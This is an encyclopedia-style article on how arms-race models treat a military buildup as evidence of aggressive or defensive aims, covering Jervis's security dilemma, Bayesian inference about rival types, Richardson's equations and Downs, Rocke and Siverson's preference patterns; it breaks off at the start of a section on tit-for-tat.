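# Military buildups as evidence of aggressive or defensive aims in arms-race models

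## Security seekers, greedy states and the inference from a buildup

A military buildup is an increase in the weapons or forces that a state keeps ready for use. An arms-race model is a simplified account, usually mathematical, of how two rival states arm in response to each other. Much of the theory concerns how a government that sees a rival adding ships or missiles can infer what the rival wants them for. The rival may mean to attack or may fear an attack, and since few weapons serve only one of these purposes, the weapons alone seldom show which is true. The judgment matters because a response that would stop an aggressor can frighten a state that was only trying to protect itself.

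### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz described the underlying difficulty in 1950 and called it the security dilemma. Later theorists mostly build on Jervis (1978). *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* argues that the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but states have few measures of that kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet to protect its shipping lanes, and the same fleet could raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did build its navy to use against Britain,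 but British ships could already reach German trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

No authority above states enforces their promises, so even states that want the same thing may fail to get it. Jervis compares their position to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best if all of them pursue the stag, but each will chase a rabbit if he doubts the others. In an arms race, the stag is mutual disarmament, and the worst outcome is being the only one disarmed. He found officials reasoning along similar lines in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author ranked three outcomes (Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, both build) and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

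### Two models, two opposite replies

In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis restated his two earlier accounts of how such rivalries go wrong. In the spiral model, each side wrongly believes the other threatens its vital interests, relies on threats to keep the peace, and so confirms the other's fears. In the deterrence model, which he also calls the World War II model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing its opponents are to fight, and their offers of compromise encourage the mistake.

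The spiral and deterrence models give contradictory advice. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the two models, conciliation is safer than threats in the spiral model, and the reverse is true in the deterrence model. Faced with a buildup, a believer in the spiral model will want to calm the rival, while a believer in the deterrence model will want to match the buildup. Either policy does harm in the wrong case, because threats drive a frightened state to arm further and concessions persuade an ambitious one that its next demand will succeed.

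*Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (Glaser 1992) lists five assumptions behind the deterrence model: the adversary is highly expansionist, the two sides have few interests in common, the adversary understands that the defender does not want to expand, the adversary sees concessions as weakness, and a state's credibility in one dispute carries over to others. The third matters most for interpreting a buildup, because fear cannot explain the weapons of an adversary that knows it has nothing to fear.

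American officials sometimes took this for granted. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was contemplating aggression, and Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary. Jervis argues that a government that reasons like this will treat any objection or counter-buildup as proof of aggressive aims, since it can think of no innocent reason for one. He reports a related argument from Richard Perle, a former assistant secretary of defense, that the United States should build weapons when in doubt about Soviet intentions. If the Russians are aggressive, the weapons will be needed, and if they are not, the only loss will be money. This argument omits the risk described by the spiral model, that a harmless rival may become frightened and arm in response.

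Governments have also mistaken a greedy state for a security seeker. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War, and their policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders.

Jervis concludes that the two camps disagree less about theory than about the rival's intentions. Cold War debate supports this. In an article for GW Research (2011), Glaser describes American hawks, who thought the Soviet Union was determined to change the status quo and wanted more arms, and doves, who thought it was driven largely by insecurity and wanted policies that would reduce its fear. An observer cannot choose between the models by pointing to escalation, because a series of matching buildups fits either one. Hostility between the United States and Japan, for example, rose through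 the 1930s up to the oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor, but in Jervis's reading the exchange of threats mostly exposed an existing conflict over China.

### The two types of state

Theorists divide states by motive to make the dispute precise. A security seeker gains nothing from conquest and arms only to avoid attack or coercion. A greedy state values expansion for its own sake and would exploit a weaker rival. Glaser chose the word "greedy" because "expansionist" and "aggressive" can describe a state that takes territory out of either greed or insecurity. He also avoided "status quo" because a state satisfied with its borders may still start a war if it thinks its safety requires one.

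Dividing states into security seekers and greedy states is a simplification. Glaser notes that greed comes in degrees, and in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) he adds that a greedy state may also want security. Such a state can build up its arms out of both ambition and fear, and he criticizes the spiral and deterrence models for overlooking this possibility. Most formal work still uses only two types, because they are enough to show when a state's aims can be inferred from a buildup and when they cannot.

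In game theory, a player's type is a characteristic that the player knows and others can only estimate. A state's motive is a type in this sense, because its leaders know what they would do with a military advantage, while foreigners have to guess from the weapons they see. Jervis remarks that even historians with access to every record may be unable to establish what a state intended. A correct judgment of a state's motive can also become outdated, since leaders cannot bind their successors.

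Let q be the probability that an observer assigns to the rival being greedy before seeing what the rival does. The observer's trust is 1 − q, the probability that the rival is a security seeker.

### Why a bare assurance proves little

A government can ask a rival whether its aims are aggressive, but security seekers and greedy states both have reason to give the same answer. Jervis mentions that the British often discussed putting this question to Hitler, and that the United States put it to Stalin soon after the Second World War.

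*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) considers a state that announces which interests it would fight for. If another state adjusted its demands in response, the first would make whichever announcement led to the smallest demand, true or not, and the other would learn nothing. Assurances of peaceful intent have the same problem. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) notes that every type of state, peaceful or not, would prefer its rival to stay unarmed, so one would expect them all to send whatever message best achieves this. For example, Hitler agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one, as part of what Baliga and Sjöström call an insincere dovish strategy.

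Baliga and Sjöström find an exception. A very tough state arms whatever happens, a normal state arms only if it is almost sure that its rival will, and a fairly tough state wants above all to do what its rival does. In their equilibrium, the fairly tough state sends a hawkish message because this removes its doubt about what the rival will do next. The messages then convey information and can make an arms race much less likely. But the very tough state and the normal one both send the dovish message, so a claim to be peaceful doesn't distinguish the most dangerous state from the least dangerous.

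Jervis points out that secret access to the other side's deliberations would not necessarily help, because a state that knew of the eavesdropping could use it to deceive. A costly act might persuade, and Fearon counts building weapons among the ways to make a statement of resolve costly and therefore more believable. The expense shows that a government cares enough to pay, but does not by itself show whether it cares about conquest or survival.

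### What a buildup does to an observer's belief

A signal is an observable action that one type is more likely to take than another. How far it should move an observer's belief follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If greedy states build with probability a and security seekers with probability b, then after seeing a buildup the observer should replace q with

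qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

The numerator is the probability that a state is greedy and builds up its military, and the denominator is the probability that any state, greedy or not, builds up.

Suppose that q, the probability that the rival is greedy, is 0.3, and that greedy states build with probability 0.9 and security seekers with probability 0.6. The probability that the rival is greedy and builds is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that it is a security seeker and builds is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A buildup therefore raises q to 0.27/0.69, or about 0.39. If the rival does not build, the probabilities are 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and q falls to 0.03/0.31, or about 0.10. Restraint changes the belief more than arming does here because it is rarer, and much rarer among greedy states. Security seekers differ in how exposed they are and in what weapons cost them, so 0.6 can represent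 the share that finds building worthwhile. Neither probability need imply that governments choose at random.

The table keeps q at 0.3 and varies how the two types behave.

| Probability that a greedy state builds | Probability that a security seeker builds | q after a buildup | q after no buildup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
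| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | Bayes' rule gives no answer |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The effect of a buildup on q depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. In the first two rows the ratio is 3 to 2, so a buildup changes q by the same amount in both, although it is ten times rarer in the second. The size of the buildup matters only if it changes the ratio. Even an enormous program leaves q unchanged if every state in the rival's position would undertake it. A modest purchase that greedy states make ten times as often as security seekers raises q from 0.3 to 0.81.

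A rise from 0.30 to 0.39 in the probability that a rival is greedy can change a state's decision from peaceful to hawkish. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a simple version of the security dilemma in which each state acts as a dove or a hawk. Two doves get 1 each and two hawks get 0. A hawk that meets a dove gets g, which is less than 1, and the dove loses l. A bad type, the paper's counterpart of the greedy state, always acts as a hawk. Let q be the probability that the other state is a bad type. If a normal state expects other normal states to be doves, its average payoff is (1 − q) − ql from acting as a dove and (1 − q)g from acting as a hawk. Acting as a dove is better as long as q is below (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). With g at 0.5 and l at 1, that threshold is one third, which lies between 0.30 and 0.39.

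### Separating, pooling and screening

So far the probabilities a and b have been taken as given, but in a game-theoretic model they result from the states' choices, which depend on how each state expects its rival to interpret them. The usual solution is an equilibrium in which each type does what is best for it given the observer's response, the observer responds in the best way given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Battigalli (2025) gives the definitions in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium*. In a separating equilibrium the types take different actions, so the action reveals the type, as in the last row of the table. In a pooling equilibrium all types take the same action, so the observer's belief does not change. Game theorists call cases between the two, such as 0.9 against 0.6, semi-separating.

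In a pooling equilibrium where every type builds, a failure to build has probability zero. Applying Bayes' rule to it would mean dividing by zero, so the modeler has to assume what rivals would believe about a state that held back. A conclusion that no state dares to hold back may therefore depend on that assumption.

Pooling on arms can occur even when few states are greedy. Baliga and Sjöström suppose that a very small fraction of states will arm regardless. States that are almost as inclined to arm then do so as a precaution, which gives a further group reason to arm, and so on through the population. Under certain conditions on the distribution of types, every type arms in the only equilibrium. An observer would then learn nothing about a state's type from its buildup and would have no reason to grow more suspicious.

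Glaser criticizes Jervis's argument that states often cannot infer motives from military forces and therefore tend to assume the worst. Assuming the worst would certainly produce hostility, Glaser replies, but it is a logical mistake because a state's assessment should not change without new information. To explain how rational states could spiral into hostility, a theorist has to show why greedy states would build up their forces more often than security seekers.

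An observer can also learn a state's type through screening, by offering terms, such as a treaty, that one type will accept and the other will refuse. In reassurance, a state tries to prove its own good faith through an act of restraint that a greedy state would lose too much by imitating.

The main models differ over what, if anything, makes security seekers and greedy states build at different rates. In Lewis Fry Richardson's equations, each side's arms respond automatically to the other's, so a buildup involves no decision from which to infer a motive. George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson consider rivals who do not know each other's preferences and may race even though both would have preferred restraint. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, finds that a buildup can rationally increase fear without any psychological bias, and that weak states, and states for which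 racing and war are expensive, are especially likely to hold back to signal benign intentions. Branislav Slantchev focuses more on what an opponent can learn from a state's arming about its readiness to fight. In a later model, Fearon assumes both sides have complete information, so there is no hidden motive for a buildup to reveal.

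## Richardson's equations and arming as an automatic reaction

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a Quaker physicist best known for weather forecasting. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with the Friends Ambulance Unit during the First World War and published a first version in 1919. His arms-race model reached a wide audience only in 1960, through the posthumous book *Arms and Insecurity*. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, connects the equations with a common view of how the First World War began. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary who had warned the king about the German fleet, wrote afterwards that great armaments lead inevitably to war, and Richardson cited him.

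### The equations

Let x and y be the arms of two countries, and let dx/dt and dy/dt be the speeds at which those arms are growing. Richardson's equations are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

(The letters are the usual ones for this model and have nothing to do with the probabilities and payoffs in the previous section.)

The term ky stands for fear. For every unit of arms the rival holds, the country adds k units a year to its own. The term −ax stands for the expense of the country's existing arms, which slows further growth. The constant g stands for a lasting grievance, which pushes arms upward even when the rival has none. It is negative if the country is content. The terms lx, by and h represent the same three factors for the other country.

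Some policies before the First World War did resemble a formula. Britain, for example, aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Two countries could not both meet this standard if any third country had a navy.

Under Richardson's equations, if both countries scrap all their weapons, x and y are zero, and arms then grow at the rates g and h. Mutual disarmament therefore lasts only if neither country has a grievance. Disarmament by one country alone does not last, because the term lx pushes a disarmed country to rearm for as long as its rival has weapons.

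### When a race settles and when it runs away

Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, which gives

x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b.

Each equation gives the level at which one country would stop building, given what the other has. Substituting one into the other gives the equilibrium:

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

To see whether the countries will move towards this point, suppose that y rises by one unit. The level at which the first country stops building then rises by k/a, which raises the second country's stopping level by k/a × l/b, or kl/ab. If kl/ab is below one, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the disturbance dies out, but if it is above one, each round is larger and the buildup grows without limit. The equilibrium is therefore stable when ab > kl, meaning the product of the burdens exceeds the product of the fears.

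The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the same condition formally. The distance from equilibrium changes at rates λ that solve λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both solutions are real. The distance shrinks when both are negative, which happens exactly when ab > kl.

The table shows four pairs of identical countries, all with a = b = 1.

| Fear (k = l) | Grievance (g = h) | Equilibrium for each country | What happens |
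|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Arms settle at 2 |
| 1.2 | 1 | −5 | Arms grow without limit |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | Arms settle at 2 |
| 1.2 | −1 | 5 | Arms fall if both start below 5 and grow without limit if both start above it |

With k = l = 1.2 and g = h = 1, kl is 1.44, which is greater than ab at 1. Two countries that start with no arms each have about 9 units after five years, 32 after ten and 268 after twenty.

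The last row is the purest case of the spiral model. Both countries are content, and if each starts with 4 units, they disarm completely in about eight years. If each starts with 6, they race without end, although neither wants anything from the other. Richardson had this possibility in mind when he remarked that much of what people blame as aggressive intentions is really defensiveness, which in his terms means that they mistake a large k for a large g.

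Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the gap between the two arsenals instead of the rival's total. In that version, arms levels settle whatever the coefficients. He judged it inadequate because arms races do occur, though he had no doubt that this kind of rivalry had some effect.

Adding countries can also destabilize a race. Smith notes that three countries may keep building up arms without limit even though any two of them alone would reach a stable level. For example, suppose each has a burden of 1 and a fear of 0.6 towards each of the others. Any two are stable because the product of their fears, 0.36, is less than the product of their burdens, 1. With all three, the race is unstable because each country's combined fear of 1.2 exceeds its burden.

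### Fear and grievance behind the same arsenal

Richardson's fear and grievance roughly match the motives of the two types of state, since a security seeker arms because its rival is armed and a greedy state would arm anyway. But Richardson's constant g covers ambitions as well as grievances, and a country may resent the loss of a province without wanting anything beyond it. A greedy state also has reason to respond to its rival's arms, because a better-armed rival is harder to conquer.

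Even if fear and grievance corresponded exactly to the two types, the size of an arsenal would not distinguish them. Two of the pairs in the table settle at 2 units each. Fear and grievance each contribute 1 unit in the pair with k = 0.5 and g = 1, while fear contributes 1.5 and grievance 0.5 in the pair with k = 0.75 and g = 0.5. Any pair of identical countries with a burden of 1 and g = 2(1 − k) settles at the same level, from countries driven purely by grievance (k = 0, g = 2) to countries driven almost purely by fear.

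An observer who had watched these races from the start could more easily tell the two pairs apart. Starting with no arms, each country in the more aggrieved pair would have 1.26 units after two years, compared with 0.79 in the more fearful pair. A still clearer test would be for one country to disarm and stay disarmed. Its rival would then settle at g/a, which is 1 unit for the aggrieved country and 0.5 for the fearful one. Both methods assume that the coefficients stay fixed, and the second requires one country to remain defenseless.

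### European military budgets before 1914

Richardson tested the model on the arms race between France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, but he first had to redefine x and y. In 1935 he had described x as a group's preparedness for war. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, Richardson (1938) defined it as threats minus co-operation, where co-operation includes trade, travel and correspondence. A negative x then makes sense because it means that co-operation outweighs threats.

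Let U and V be the two alliances' annual defense budgets, and let U₀ and V₀ be constant allowances for co-operation, so that x = U − U₀ and y = V − V₀. The alliances were of similar size, so Richardson assumed that they had the same fear and the same burden (k = l and a = b). Adding the two equations then gives

d(U + V)/dt = (k − a)(U + V − C), where C = U₀ + V₀ − (g + h)/(k − a).

If the model is right, a graph of the yearly growth in total spending against its level should be a straight line with slope k − a, and growth should be zero when spending equals C. Richardson's budget figures, in millions of pounds, were as follows.

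| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Total above 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | 4 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 10 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 20 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 44 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 94 |

Five budgets give four yearly changes. Plotted against spending, these changes lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. The line reaches zero growth at about £195 million (Richardson's own figure was £194 million). The amount spent above that level roughly doubled every year. Richardson concluded that goodwill between the alliances would have been just enough to offset £194 million of military spending, and that the race began because they were spending £199 million.

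Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes Richardson's reaction. He was "incredulous about the marvelously good fit" but could find no simple mistake, and he decided that foreign politics in those years had had "a rather machine-like quality".

The fit is less informative about motives than it looks. If the equations hold, the slope shows that fear outweighed burden by 0.73, but not how large either was. Grievance is even harder to recover, because it enters only through C, where it is combined with goodwill. Goodwill worth £195 million and no grievances would produce the same line as goodwill worth £295 million and grievances that added £73 million to the budgets every year. The line also doesn't prove that the alliances were reacting to each other. The total would follow the same path if each alliance's spending above some base grew by its own momentum at the rate of 0.73 a year,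 regardless of what its rival did.

Richardson's figures also fit his equations less well when the alliances are treated separately. Under his assumptions, the gap between the two alliances' budgets should have approached a fixed value, with each year's change less than half the previous one. Instead, the gap grew from £31.4 million in 1909 to £34.0 million, £40.7 million and £51.3 million over the next three years, then narrowed to £44.4 million in 1913, when German spending jumped. Unequal coefficients might explain this, but five years of data are too few to estimate them all.

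### Later tests of action and reaction

Later researchers tried to measure directly whether one country's arms respond to another's. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, blamed Richardson's crude methods for several questionable or mistaken inferences and warned against being impressed by close fits to short series. With six observations and four explanatory variables, a model must explain more than 99% of the variation to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Richardson's line, which has one explanatory variable, passes that kind of test easily. More realistic models need more variables, but many arms races are too short to provide enough observations for them.

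Rivals' arms also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one influence. Rattinger cites, as an example, a 1971 study of the Middle East arms race by the economist John Lambelet. Lambelet's model matched the race closely up to 1965, although many of its coefficients were not statistically significant.

Smith describes further difficulties. A country's arms last year very strongly predict its arms this year, whatever its rival does. Estimates can change with the exchange rate used to compare budgets, the years chosen and the other variables included. With so many choices, a researcher can keep trying versions until one confirms what he already believed. A test may also fail because arms were measured poorly, rather than because the countries don't react to each other.

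Smith reports that most surveys of this work find only limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations. Some of the better evidence came from India and Pakistan, whose military spending fitted an action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997. That pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) also notes that earlier studies had found little sign of a clear-cut arms race between rivals, and points to the poor results for Turkey and Greece in particular.

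Some scholars conclude that the reaction is largely an illusion. Smith reports the view of the political scientist Dieter Senghaas, who argued that the histories of individual weapons systems make the action-reaction account highly dubious at best, and that arms programs follow the internal demands of national armaments policy. Statistics don't establish that rivals react to each other either, because purely domestic growth, mutual reaction and a shared response to a third country can all produce the same rising curves. A government trying to interpret a rival's buildup therefore has no dependable estimate of k with which to attribute the new weapons to fear.

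### The missing decisions

The main theoretical objection, which Fearon (2011) raises in *Arming and Arms Races*, is that Richardson's states react automatically and have no choice about how much to arm or whether to attack. The weapons are never used in the model, so the equations don't explain why states would want them. Richardson suggested that a runaway race could lead to war, but Smith observes that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead.

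This omission matters for judging motives. A state in Richardson's model cannot consider how others will interpret its program, hold back to calm its rival, or build more than it needs in order to look tough.

Richardson anticipated part of the complaint. He wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". On this reading, the model is a warning about what happens when governments act out of habit and alarm, and a government that notices the danger can escape it. The reply has some force, since military planning does run partly on routine. But it weakens the model as an explanation, because a race that failed to follow the equations would show only that someone had stopped to think. Britain's two-navy rule was itself a policy that ministers had adopted and could abandon.

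### Reaction curves from states that choose

A stronger defense is that states that choose their arms policies deliberately may still behave much as Richardson described. Rattinger lists studies from 1951 onwards that treated arms policies as deliberate strategies. Intriligator, in *Some simple models of arms races* (1964), restated Richardson's model using reaction curves, which show a country's best stock of weapons given its opponent's stock.

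A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a government would like a force of ry + m, where r is how much it wants for each unit its rival has and m is what it wants regardless. It dislikes falling short, and it dislikes paying for weapons. If it chooses x to minimize

(ry + m − x)² + cx²,

where c measures how much it minds the expense, its best choice is x = (ry + m)/(1 + c). This is a straight line like Richardson's. If the government closes a fraction v of the distance to that level each year, then

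dx/dt = v(ry + m)/(1 + c) − vx,

which is his equation with k = vr/(1 + c), g = vm/(1 + c) and a = v. Setting v, r and c to 1 and m to 2 gives k = 0.5, g = 1 and a = 1, the more aggrieved of the two pairs that settled at 2.

The coefficients now mean something different. The fatigue coefficient a becomes the speed at which the government adjusts its forces, and the expense of arms appears as a lower k and g. Smith mentions another reading, in which a reflects bureaucratic inertia. An estimate of a = 1 would not show which reading is correct. The coefficient r is also ambiguous, because a security seeker and a greedy state both want more arms when a rival has more, the first so that it can hold out and the second so that it can still win.

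Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, give a fuller derivation. Each country divides its output between consumption, new weapons and the upkeep of old ones to get the most benefit from consumption and defense over time. The value of its missiles comes from a model of a possible nuclear war. Military planners work out how best to fight that war, allowing for missile flight times and uncertainty about whether an enemy silo is already empty. Political leaders then use the results to decide how many missiles to buy. If additional weapons add less and less to defense, the two countries have an equilibrium at a finite level of arms.

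Whether countries reach an equilibrium depends on how far ahead they look. Brito and Intriligator find the equilibrium stable when each country takes the other's present stock as given, much as in Richardson's equations. They also review Brito's earlier work, in which stability becomes doubtful once each country uses the size and growth of its rival's arsenal to forecast future stocks. In a later paper, summarized by Smith, Brito and Intriligator argue that Richardson's approach fails for technologies in which each addition to a force is worth more than the last. A race may then have a high and a low equilibrium, and arms control might move the countries from one to the other.

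These models answer the criticism that Richardson's states buy weapons automatically, but they leave out private motives. A government in these models may study a rival's buildup to predict how many missiles it will face, but it already knows what the rival wants, so it learns nothing about the rival's aims from the buildup.

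## Downs, Rocke and Siverson on rivals who do not know each other's preferences

Governments usually have to answer a rival's buildup without knowing whether the rival would accept mutual restraint. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) focus on this problem in *Arms Races and Cooperation*. They ask how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation can slow an arms race when rivals may want different things and misjudge each other. Their examples come from races that did not end in war. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had listed eight of these, from the Anglo-French rivalry of 1840–1866 to the US-Soviet contest, which was still under way.

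### Different preferences behind the same buildup

If each of two states either arms or holds back, there are four possible outcomes. A state's preference pattern is the order in which it ranks them. In the table, 4 is the state's best outcome and 1 its worst.

| Pattern | Both hold back | Only this state arms | Both arm | Only the rival arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
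| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

A state with Stag Hunt preferences arms only if it expects its rival to arm. A state with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences would most like to arm alone, but it still prefers mutual restraint to a race. For a state with Chicken preferences, a race is the worst outcome. A state with Deadlock preferences prefers a race to mutual restraint. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the introduction to the collection containing the arms-race article, Oye (1985) uses the word Deadlock whenever at least one side ranks a race above mutual restraint.

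In a later article, *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1987) say the only formal requirement for an arms race is that each side prefers racing to holding back while the other arms. Stag Hunt, Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock meet this requirement, but Chicken does not, and Downs and colleagues leave it out as too unstable to describe continual arming. They add that some of the patterns they exclude can produce a race when information is poor. For instance, two states with Chicken preferences may both arm because each expects the other to give way.

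Once both sides are arming, an observer cannot tell a Stag Hunt rival from a Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock one, because arming is the best reply to an armed rival in all three. The observer would learn more if one side held back. A Stag Hunt rival that trusted the restraint to last would hold back too, while a rival of either other type would arm if there were only one round. Only repeated dealings can separate Prisoner's Dilemma from Deadlock, because a Prisoner's Dilemma rival may give up a brief advantage for lasting mutual restraint, which a Deadlock rival does not want.

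A state's preferences about arming do not always reveal whether it is greedy or a security seeker. A greedy state would rather be armed against an unarmed rival than share restraint with it, which rules out Stag Hunt. But a security seeker can have Stag Hunt, Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock preferences. It may have Prisoner's Dilemma preferences because it feels safest with a margin of superiority, or Deadlock preferences because the same weapons protect it from a third country. Domestic politics can also make a race attractive, and Oye notes that the arms-race article examines domestic influences on the rivals' payoffs. Learning that a rival prefers racing to mutual restraint should therefore raise q, the probability that it is greedy, but not to 1.

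Theorists have found the Prisoner's Dilemma more interesting than Deadlock because it poses the puzzle of why two states fail to reach an outcome they both want. Oye repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning against assuming that such a puzzle exists. When states are in conflict, the first possibility to consider is that they have no mutual interest.

The disarmament talks of 1955 show why the warning matters. By May, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, but the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified American documents to argue that the United States did not want an agreement at the time, so the game was Deadlock. An observer could easily have concluded instead that both countries wanted disarmament but did not trust each other. Soviet officials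 in 1955 had to work out American preferences without one of Evangelista's documents, a memorandum by the secretary of defense that became available in full only in July 1989.

### Four sources of error

Downs and colleagues name four kinds of uncertainty that complicate a race: strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control.

Strategic misrepresentation is deliberate deception about arms or preferences. A state in Deadlock may claim to want disarmament so that its rival takes the blame for the race, and a weak state may exaggerate its forces. One of the article's sources, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush's study of Soviet strategic power, covers the years when Nikita Khrushchev boasted of far more long-range missiles than he had.

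Intelligence can be poor even when nobody is lying. For the naval race between Britain and France, the article draws on Richard Cobden, a British politician who thought his country's repeated alarms about French shipbuilding had little basis. Suppose that greedy states always arm and security seekers never do, but that reports of the rival's move are wrong one time in five. If q starts at 0.3, a report of arming raises q to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, rather than to 1 as it would with perfect intelligence. A report of restraint lowers q to about 0.10, so an observer's errors can help a greedy state as well as hurt a security seeker.

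A government may also count the rival's forces correctly but misinterpret them. A cut in troops, for example, could reflect goodwill, a shortage of money or a switch to nuclear weapons. The rival may also not fully control its own forces. Downs and colleagues cite Graham Allison's account that President Kennedy had wanted American missiles withdrawn from Turkey but found them still there during the Cuban missile crisis. They note that other research challenges this account. If Allison was right, a Soviet analyst who took the missiles as evidence of what Kennedy wanted would have been wrong, because nobody had carried out the order to remove them.

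The article centers on uncertainty about preferences but contains no formal signalling model, which would have an equilibrium where each type's choice of arms and the rival's beliefs are consistent with each other. Downs and colleagues mostly analyze the payoffs of one participant at a time. They also dismiss Wagner's use of the extensive form as "unnecessarily cumbersome", though signalling models normally need it to set out who moves when and what each player knows. Their formal exercise, as Oye describes it, is a simple simulation of how a strategy of reciprocity performs when states cannot perfectly recognize each other's moves or control their own. Kydd later supplied a signalling game.

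Others also tend to omit the variety of patterns when they cite the article. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, for instance, lists it among works that treat arms levels as resembling a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Matching the remedy to the preferences

A state acts unilaterally when it changes its own forces regardless of what its rival does. This is most likely to succeed in Stag Hunt, where a rival that feels safe has no reason to arm. In Prisoner's Dilemma, a state that holds back unconditionally gives its rival the best possible outcome and no reason to change. In Deadlock, restraint saves the rival some effort but does not make it want to stop arming.

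A state can also change the payoffs, for example by giving up means of attack. The article quotes Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, on a settlement that removed a line of Belgian fortresses as points of attack on France. Palmerston thought France should see in it "signal and unequivocal proofs of the pacific spirit" of the other powers. Oye points out that such measures may leave the state that takes them easier to exploit. A government that reduces its ability to attack may also reduce its ability to defend itself.

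Building defenses avoids that danger but may not slow the race. Downs and colleagues consider defenses that make each of the rival's weapons 10% less effective. The rival then needs more weapons to destroy a given target, which raises its purchases, but the added cost also discourages it from trying, which lowers them. Which effect is larger depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the rival cuts the striking power it buys when that power becomes 1% more expensive. With an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel and the rival buys as many weapons as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, it buys about 5% more, and with an elasticity of 1.5, about 5% fewer. A rival may therefore respond to purely defensive measures with a buildup, even if its aims have not changed.

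Tacit bargaining means influencing a rival through conditional actions, without relying on diplomacy. It suits Prisoner's Dilemma because a state can offer to hold back as long as its rival does and threaten to resume arming if the rival cheats. Downs and Rocke quote a 1985 proposal of this kind by the physicist Richard Garwin. The United States would build 400 small missiles and temporarily withdraw half its nuclear forces, sending submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 meters of earth over missile silos and putting bombers into storage. It would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks and make the cuts permanent if the Soviets did so.

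Negotiation can help in Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma by defining what counts as a violation and arranging inspections. A promise alone is not enough, even in Stag Hunt, because a state that secretly intends to arm still gains if its rival holds back (a payoff of 3 instead of 2). Two races on Huntington's list ended at about the time of naval treaties, one between Argentina and Chile in 1902 and the other between Japan and the United States in 1922. But governments do not always negotiate. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) contrasts the long record of Soviet-American arms diplomacy with a nineteenth-century naval competition between Britain and France that had none.

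In Deadlock, at least one side prefers an arms race to mutual restraint, so an agreement limited to restraint cannot succeed. The parties would have to change what is at stake, perhaps by linking arms to trade or another dispute. Oye adds that a government can try to change how its rival understands its own interests. In the first strategic arms talks, for example, American negotiators tried to teach Soviet officials the logic of mutual assured destruction. A failed offer can still be useful to an observer, since a proposed treaty may help screen rivals by their preferences.

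### Tit-for-tat and misread moves

The best-known strategy for tacit bargaining is tit-for-tat, in which a player holds back in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous by showing how well it performed in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Its success depends on how much the players care about the future.

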